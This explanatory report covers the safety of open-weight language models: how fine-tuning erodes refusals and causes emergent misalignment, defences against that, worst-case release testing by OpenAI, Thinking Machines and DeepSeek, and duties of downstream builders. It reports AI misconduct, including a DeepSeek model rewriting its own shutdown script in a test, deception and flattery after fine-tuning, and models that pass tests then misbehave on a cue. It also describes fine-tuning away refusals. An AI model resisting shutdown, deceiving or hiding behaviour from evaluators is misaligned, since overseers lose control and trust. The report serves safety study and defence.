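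When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself, because their test also asks about harm and safety. To avoid that problem, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a test that drops every question on the subject of the fine-tuning data (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these versions showed almost no emergent misalignment.

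Good training data can therefore weaken refusals, but it rarely seems to cause this broader change. A few errors in the clinic's notes probably wouldn't cause it either. In research that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, though the threshold could be lower for medical advice.

Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also differ in what they do wrong. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with similar totals had very different profiles.

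### What a developer can do during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the new data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 did not help, and all three rates were still far above the original model's 5.5%. *DataRx* found that random mixing gave highly inconsistent results across safety datasets, and concluded that some safety examples teach a model much more than others.

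Another approach limits how far fine-tuning can move the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues protected the opening tokens of each answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the example answer pulls on the weights in full. In their version, the pull of token *t* is multiplied by

*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + exp(*β*ₜ log(*π*(*y*ₜ) / *π*₀(*y*ₜ))))

Here *π*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives the token, and *π*₀(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the original chat model gave it. At the start of training the two are equal, so *w*ₜ is 1. As training makes the token more likely, *w*ₜ falls, and *β*ₜ controls how fast. The team set *β*ₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has doubled a token's probability, *w*ₜ is 0.4 for the third token of the answer but 0.97 for the thirtieth.

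The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary → protected | Task score, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

The method prevented most of the loss with little reduction in task performance, except in mathematics. A Gemma model in the same experiment barely needed the method, since ordinary fine-tuning left its rate of harmful answers below 3% on all three datasets.

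Other methods directly restrict changes to the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which subtracts the weights of an unaligned version of a model from those of the aligned one to indicate which directions of change matter for safety. If a LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with the part that lies along them. The clinic's firm could use SafeLoRA only if it had both versions of the model. A related method, AsFT, applies a similar constraint at every training step.

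An upstream developer can also prepare the model before others fine-tune it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested models that had some of their weights pruned, or deleted, before fine-tuning on Dolly. Compared with unpruned models after the same training, the average harmfulness score was 88% lower for Llama 3.1 8B, 59% lower for Qwen2.5 14B and 32% lower for Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model.

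Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun to rise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss.

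These results are compatible if stopping early means accepting a slightly worse fit to the data. Schreiber and Goldstein accept the worse fit, while Zhang's team compared runs that fit equally well. Early stopping failed for reckless medical advice because misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task progress. Intermediate copies of GPT-4o were not available, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

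Some remedies only hide the problem. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model associates the behaviour with that request. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues also note that some treated models pass standard tests and then misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue.

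### Safeguards built to withstand further training

All the measures taken during fine-tuning depend on the downstream developer choosing to use them. Upstream developers would prefer a safeguard that holds whatever the recipient does, and researchers have tried to build one into post-training with methods such as circuit breaking and TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards.

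Model safeguards have not held up well against fine-tuning in outside tests. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Researchers proposing stronger defences often report that these withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because one step usually covers several examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples.

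Varying the attack gives better evidence that some evaluations overstated how well defences hold up. A defence that withstands fine-tuning with one learning rate or dataset can fail with another, and methods such as TAR train against only a narrow range of attacks. Casper and colleagues add that more durable methods tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. They leave open whether post-training can ever remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough, and suggest running these methods for much longer or starting them during pretraining.

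## How does a developer test whether weights are fit to release?

A developer has to test the most dangerous version of the model that someone else could make from the weights, because the safeguards released with the model may not last. The usual approach is to remove the model's refusals, train it further on a dangerous subject, and compare the result with models already available. OpenAI and Thinking Machines did this for open-weight models and concluded that release added little risk. It is less clear how much added risk would be too much, because OpenAI, Z.AI and DeepSeek leave that to judgment rather than publishing a numerical limit.

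### Testing what the weights could become

Developers have often estimated the dangers of an open release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. On one test they ran, which asks for long written answers about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it scored above human experts.

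Worst-case testing estimates the most that a capable attacker could get out of the weights. Such an attacker can train the model to stop refusing and to be better at a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues note that the second change can happen without bad intent, for example when someone improves a model's general scientific ability.

Fine-tuning is one of several changes to consider. Tse and colleagues add steering, pruning and merging the model with another one, and recommend that auditors get full access to the weights. A worst-case test comes closer than ordinary prompting to the limit of what the model can do, but it can't prove that it has reached that limit. Released weights remain available, so someone may apply a better training method to them years later.

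The developer also needs to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If equally capable weights are already on Hugging Face, releasing another set adds little risk. The estimate depends on which models the developer uses for comparison. An attacker might misuse a closed model through a jailbreak, but its owner can fix the vulnerability or close the attacker's account. Evidence that an open model is weaker than a closed one is therefore less reassuring than evidence that it is weaker than another open one.

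### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods on a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b.

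They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and its general ability did not decline. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in computer security. They did not publish the resulting weights.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level that triggers stronger precautions under its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table shows how the modified gpt-oss compared on the four main biology tests.

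| What the test measures | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No reliable difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Reducing the biology text in pretraining made no visible difference to the model's biology scores.

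The study deliberately gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, not to the other open models in the comparison. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the study is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added. But it also does not establish how dangerous the existing models already were.

In computer security, the researchers trained the model on hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones and on simulated networks. It remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High in this area. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level for fine-tuning to bring it there.

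Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available but would not substantially advance it. This helped OpenAI decide to release the weights. The finding applies only to the models of 2025, and a developer who repeated the study today would need to compare its model with much stronger ones.

### What METR could check

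METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, and METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented.

One of these concerned the test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. This test was especially important because o3 had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. An early version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on examples closer to what the test measured, which made the attack more realistic.

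OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but cannot check how OpenAI used them to reach its decision.

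METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to review whether publishing the weights was wise, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

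### Thinking Machines and Inkling

On July 31, 2026, the American company Thinking Machines explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* how it had assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Because neither was among the most capable models of the time, the company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

The company's own tests covered weapons, offensive computer security and a wide range of other misuse, including tasks in which the model used tools. The company also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models. A separate study used fine-tuning to try to find the worst the models could do.

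Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, each in a different area:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in computer security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

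This is broader than the gpt-oss study, which covered only biology and computer security. It includes harms that need no special expertise, such as encouraging self-harm, for which a comparison with o3's laboratory skills would be useless.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. As well as comparing capabilities, the company considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, could make an existing harmful capability easier to use. A model can add risk this way even if it scores no higher than the models already available.

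Safety results in line with those of other open models are reassuring only if it was acceptable to release those models, and their developers may have tested them far less carefully.

### When small additions accumulate

Suppose every developer compares its model with the best open one available and publishes if the difference is small. If *R*ₖ is the risk after the *k*-th release, each developer looks only at one step, *R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁. The steps add up:

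(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀

gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on the SecureBio tests. If ten releases each added 4 points, the best open score would rise by 40 points, yet each developer could truthfully report a small increase over the previous model.

Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to test scores. Forty points might make no practical difference if another obstacle, such as a lack of laboratory skill, still stops the attacker, or the last four points might matter more than all the others together. Defences can also improve between releases. Developers can't distinguish these cases by comparing a model with the previous one. They need an absolute limit, or at least a baseline that stays fixed from one release to the next.

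Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that one company's restraint does not remove anybody else's model. This reply is good if the other releases would happen anyway, but weaker if companies publish partly because their competitors do, since each release then makes the next more likely. Another problem with the marginal approach is that a single careless release makes every later model of similar strength look safe.

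Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound and ask developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed what they should release. They do not say how large an accumulated increase is too large.

### Lower thresholds and three zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 combines worst-case and marginal analysis with limits that do not depend on what competitors have published. These limits, called "red lines", are outcomes that a developer should treat as unacceptable, in areas such as computer attacks and biological threats. The framework takes them from an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger precautions.

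The developer judges how close a model is to a risk threshold by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once hospitals and software companies have better defences. Published weights reach every country at once, though, so strong defences in one country do not show that a release is safe elsewhere.

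Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor use or block accounts after release. The framework does not specify how much lower that level should be.

It then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from likely modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
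| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release |

Publishing weights makes the most difference in the yellow zone, where a company would usually rely on identity checks and filters to make a closed model's risk tolerable. So in practice, a yellow rating is mostly a reason to keep the weights private for now. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only help others defend themselves.

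### Staged release

According to its own framework, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, citing the danger that people could use it for both defence and attack. It then gave broader access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished the safety evaluations and prepared the release.

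Each stage gives the developer a chance to find faults while it can still correct them, and gives defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines suggests adding hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the company's servers. The developer could then see how the model changes when trained on other people's data, which ordinary API use does not show. The company acknowledges that widening access each time also admits more people who might misuse the model, and says the stages have to move quickly or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

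Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes release tiers that depend on demonstrated safety rather than on precedent or commercial pressure. A fixed schedule that ends in publication regardless of the evidence would not meet that standard.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but it now approves open release separately from release on its website and API. The policy covers computer attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers in each area.

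| Tier | The model's level in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | The same approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin below the red lines |

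Rating each area separately matters because a model with modest average scores can still lead in one dangerous skill. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that keep working after publication and considers releasing the model in stages.

DeepSeek tests every model intended for open release without the filters that surround it on the company's servers. An evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI supports this practice. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The Concordia AI result suggests that it may, though a single behaviour in a test is limited evidence.

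Testing the model with its filters removed is a weaker test than OpenAI's because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The press accounts of the policy don't mention DeepSeek also fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

A model's tier also depends on which other open models have been released. Suppose a DeepSeek model is slightly better at computer attacks than any existing open model, which makes it L2. If Moonshot publishes a stronger one the next day, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis, although the model itself has not changed. According to 程, DeepSeek records each model's marginal and cumulative contribution to a risk, so its staff should be able to see a gradual rise. But the policy as reported does not make that record a condition for releasing an L1 model.

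DeepSeek's ethics committee, which applies the rules, has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases. It also reports that the company relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. However, DeepSeek promises a statement with each model that summarises the test results and gives the reasons for release. This would be a change, because the company has disclosed little about its safety training.

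The policy's status is uncertain. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that users had saved, reports that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4. The report gives no reason for the removal.

### How much testing a weaker model needs

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars or more to spend on computing. A university group that publishes a small model for medical text can't imitate that attacker, and there may be little point in trying if much stronger weights are already free. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their full framework to models near the frontier. For models well below it, they recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance, so as not to burden the many developers whose models pose little danger. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

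Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues against skipping tests. It accepts that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argues that some future model will be dangerous and that a developer has to notice this before publishing it. People discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could generate child sexual abuse material after it had been released, when nobody could recall the copies.

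The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer needs some testing to know that a model is well below the frontier. General scores are not enough, because a small model trained on genomes or software flaws could be ordinary at most tasks but exceptionally capable at a dangerous one. A model that runs on a laptop can also give an existing capability to people who did not have it before.

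A reasonable minimum for a weaker model would be to fine-tune away its refusals, which takes little data or computing power, and then compare it with the best open models in each dangerous subject. If it is clearly less capable in all of them, an expensive attempt to train it to be more dangerous is unlikely to change the release decision. If it comes close in even one, the developer should make that attempt in that subject before publishing the weights. Hard cases will be common among leading open-weight developers, whose best models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones.

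## What must a developer who builds on the model do?

A developer who builds on an open-weight model has to decide what the product is for, choose a model that suits it, and test again after any fine-tuning, because the upstream developer tested a different model in a different setting. The downstream developer also has to add filters, give users a way to report problems, and keep up with fixes. Upstream developers openly acknowledge much of this. Few people who publish fine-tuned models document any safety work, though some may do such work without recording it.

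### What upstream developers leave to the builder

In its 2024 guide, Meta asks builders to assess the risks of their own use and gives them specific duties, such as blocking uploads of illegal images, vetting any outside tool connected to the model, and checking that the model fully supports the product's language. A model may write fluent Swahili because its training data included some, even if nobody tuned or tested it for safety in that language. Meta published a successor to the guide, the *Developer Use Guide*, with Llama 4. It also covers the stages from fine-tuning to deployment, and adds advice on agents, reasoning and system-level safeguards.

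OpenAI warned in its gpt-oss model card that developers will "in some contexts" need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A firm that moves from OpenAI's API to the downloaded weights therefore loses some protection unless it adds its own safeguards.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek similarly advised developers who use open models in their services to adopt "comparable risk control measures", as tech360.tv reported. The company had found that R1 became "relatively unsafe" without its external risk controls, according to Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek*. Unlike Meta's guide, DeepSeek's advice includes no procedure for adopting such measures.

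The table sets out the builder's work in order.

| Builder's step | What the upstream developer has usually done | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and content policy | Written a general policy | The product's users and local rules |
| Choose a base or aligned model | Released one or both | Which refusals would get in the way |
| Check the documentation | Published a model card | Which gaps matter for this product |
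| Prepare fine-tuning data | Cleaned the pretraining text | What the builder's records contain |
| Train | Given the aligned version safety training | How much of it will survive |
| Re-test | Tested the original weights | How the finished product behaves |
| Add filters | Sometimes released filter models | What this product should block |
| Open a reporting channel | Given an address for feedback | What users run into |
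| Follow updates | Published fixes | Who still runs the old version |

### Choosing a policy and a model

A builder can start its content policy from a published list of harms. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* suggests one from the industry group MLCommons, with 13 categories that include self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. The builder then has to adapt the list. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency did this for its own chatbots. According to the paper, a maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful content but a lot about wrong technical details, while hate is unacceptable in a companion chatbot, even if an occasional false statement is tolerable. The paper advises splitting a category only when its parts need different treatment, and having legal, product, technical and compliance staff check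 the list.

Most builders should start from an aligned model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same tests. The base version scored 17 points lower at resisting harmful requests and 35 points lower at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. A builder who starts from a base model has to supply all the safety training. This makes sense mainly when the aligned version's refusals would spoil the product and the builder has the data to do that training.

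The model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the weights, comes next. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had some safety information, but often only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. A developer can't do much with such a warning without the test method or the failures observed. More popular models were no better documented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's design and computing needs, but few described safety tests or limitations in depth.

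A developer can use the specific results in a model's card. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page carries Meta's card for a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026. Meta reports that 28.4% of attacks succeeded in one test of the model as an agent, and it recommends that a person confirm any action the agent can't undo. It also says it tested common uses, such as chatbots, with safeguards filtering the prompts and answers, so a developer who leaves out the filters can't rely on those results. Meta trained the model on data in more than 100 languages but did not evaluate the model in all of them.

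Model cards omit some relevant facts. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, but the cards don't mention it. Cards also rarely explain whether a model was trained on another model's answers, so a builder can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that outsiders can't verify that a model wasn't trained on the questions in its safety tests unless the developer publishes the training data.

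### Preparing the data and training

Fine-tuning data should resemble what the product's users will write, in the languages they will use. In its guide, Meta tells builders to divide the data into three parts, for training, for adjusting the settings and for the final test, and recommends checking it for bias. As in pretraining, deleting every problematic example can backfire, so adding examples can often work better.

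If people write or label the examples, they need written instructions. Meta says these should cover the exact task, plenty of examples, the policy categories, the languages, the number of items needed and the sources annotators may not use. It also suggests having two or three people review each item and asking a privacy specialist whether annotators should see customers' data.

Removing toxic text from the data will not protect the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that some harmless examples also weaken safety, and that these are hard to catch because toxicity filters pass them. Their format may matter more than their subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most. Medical notes contain many lists, so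 the clinic's firm has reason to test several formats.

During training, the builder can mix examples of refusals into the data or use a method that limits how much the model changes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, a field that studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. It also found that safety fell further when the training data contained some harmful examples, which is a reason to screen data from outside suppliers. Saving copies of the model during training lets the builder return to an earlier copy if a later one fails the safety tests.

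### Testing the finished product

Goh and colleagues recommend testing the whole application from the outside, as a user would experience it, instead of testing the model alone. Earlier studies they cite found that connecting a model to a document search or slightly changing its system prompt can make it less safe.

Goh and colleagues' agency wrote 1,600 test prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce another 33,600, an average of 21 variants per prompt. It tested two chatbots that were about to open to the public and found problems early enough for the teams to fix them. A language model judged whether each chatbot had refused. Goh and colleagues advise checking such a judge against human ratings, because its mistakes directly affect the safety score.

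They give no general pass mark, because acceptable risk differs between organisations. They suggest using the first results as a baseline and reading the failures to decide which are tolerable. A model with a perfect score may still fail on other prompts. Developers can still launch a model with a poor score if something else reduces the risk, such as requiring users to log in. The score doesn't measure usefulness, so the developer has to test that separately.

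### Filter models and how accurate they are

A filter model checks whether a user's message or the main model's answer breaks a policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, handles text and images and sorts content into fixed hazard categories, including self-harm, sexual content and false information about voting procedures (NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025)). Developers can also fine-tune Llama Guard on their own data.

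Fixed categories work best for openly harmful content. Goh and colleagues give the example of a shop's refund chatbot that answers a message about self-harm kindly and with sound advice. A general filter would allow the answer, though the shop may have decided that its chatbot should not discuss self-harm.

Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta model, checks for attempts to manipulate the main model. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the 86-million-parameter version was trained on attacks in English and other languages, while the 22-million-parameter version suits products that need only English. Meta advises combining its filters with others, since no single filter prevents every risk.

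With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the builder instead writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about the policy and the content together before giving a decision. The builder can therefore change the policy without retraining the filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The table gives results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

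| Model | Every policy judged correctly | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without filter training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. A filter that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 47%.

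The F1 columns can look better than they are. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A filter's precision falls as harmful content gets rarer, just as wrongful refusals outnumber correct ones. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a test set where one message in ten is harmful, its precision is 82% and its F1 is 81%. In a product where one message in a thousand is harmful, its precision is about 4%, so 96 of every 100 flagged messages are harmless. The builder has to decide how to treat users whose messages are flagged. Wrongly sending someone a gentler reply does much less harm than wrongly closing their account.

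OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reads, but safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on one H100 chip (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*), which at $4 an hour costs about $2,900 a month to run continuously. OpenAI tested the models' language skills only in chat, not in judging content against a policy.

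### Reports and updates

After launch, users will find failures that the tests missed. Meta recommends adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with space for a comment, and having staff track the rate of complaints and read the complaints and a sample of other answers. It also tells builders to explain the product's limits to users and never to imply that the product is human. The upstream developer learns of a failure only if somebody passes the report on. For Muse Glimmer, Meta takes reports through its Hugging Face page.

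Fixes to a model have to reach the developers who build on it. Some early Muse Glimmer files contained a faulty prompt template, which could give the model conflicting instructions about how long to reason. Meta corrected the files and posted a notice asking people to download them again. A Chinese standards body warned in 2025 that flaws in open models can pass into the products built on them and are harder to repair there, tech360.tv reported. Downstream developers should therefore record which version they use, assign someone to check for notices, and repeat their safety tests after every update.

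### An example: health information in English and Swahili

Suppose the clinic's firm builds an assistant that answers patients' health questions in English and Swahili. The figures for the firm's data, tests and traffic are illustrative.

Under the policy, the assistant explains illnesses and medicines, including overdoses and contraception, but does not diagnose anyone or set a dose. If a message suggests an emergency, the assistant first tells the person to get urgent help.

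The firm considers the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI reports that the smaller model scored 80.5% on professionally translated general-knowledge questions in Portuguese but only 60.7% in Swahili. The larger one scored 72.3% in Swahili, so the firm chooses it. These scores measure knowledge, so the firm still has to find out how safely the model answers in Swahili.

The firm collects 6,000 questions with answers, half in English and half in Swahili. Swahili-speaking nurses write the Swahili questions, because questions translated from English would not reflect how patients describe symptoms or mix the two languages. Two clinicians check every answer. The firm removes names and other personal details, and includes 300 examples of good responses to dangerous requests in each language. Most answers are in prose instead of bullet points.

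Before training, the firm writes four sets of 300 test prompts in each language and decides how many failures it will accept. It runs the prompts on the original model and again on the fine-tuned one.

| Failure | Most allowed in 300 | English, before → after | Swahili, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, but no advice to get urgent help | 0 | 9 → 0 | 36 → 12 |
| Harmful request answered | 6 | 3 → 5 | 9 → 21 |
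| Harmless question refused | 9 | 24 → 6 | 18 → 8 |
| Serious medical error, as judged by a clinician | 1 | 15 → 1 | 42 → 11 |

Fine-tuning made the assistant more useful in both English and Swahili, but also more likely to answer harmful requests, especially in Swahili. It passed all four tests in English but only one in Swahili. A firm that pooled the results for the two languages, or tested only in English, could have missed the failures in Swahili.

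With zero failures in 300 prompts, the firm can be fairly confident only that the assistant misses less than 1% of emergencies like those in its test. An assistant that missed a share *p* of such emergencies would have a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 prompts, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%.

**Filters.** The firm writes its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and tests the filter in both languages, because OpenAI's published results don't cover this use in Swahili. The filter blocks 16 of the 21 harmful Swahili answers, which brings that row within the limit, but it doesn't reliably detect missing emergency advice or medical errors.

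The firm decides to launch the English version. In Swahili, the assistant finds only articles that a clinician has approved and passes other questions to a nurse. The firm will try again with more Swahili data.

**Remaining risks.** Suppose the English version receives 3,000 questions a month. If patients' questions are as hard as the test's, a rate of one serious error in 300 answers means about ten serious errors a month, so clinicians review a sample of answers every week. If 30 of the monthly questions are emergencies, a miss rate just under 1% could mean three or four missed emergencies a year. The tests also used single messages, but a patient may reveal a danger gradually over a long conversation. Medical advice may also change after the model is trained.

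### What builders actually do

Companies have become more aware of responsible AI and more of the work has become routine, but staff often lack the expertise, training and support to do it well. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. They also found that toolkits and guidelines are often poorly adapted to particular products. The studies cover AI work in general, not open-weight models specifically, and only nine included participants from Asia.

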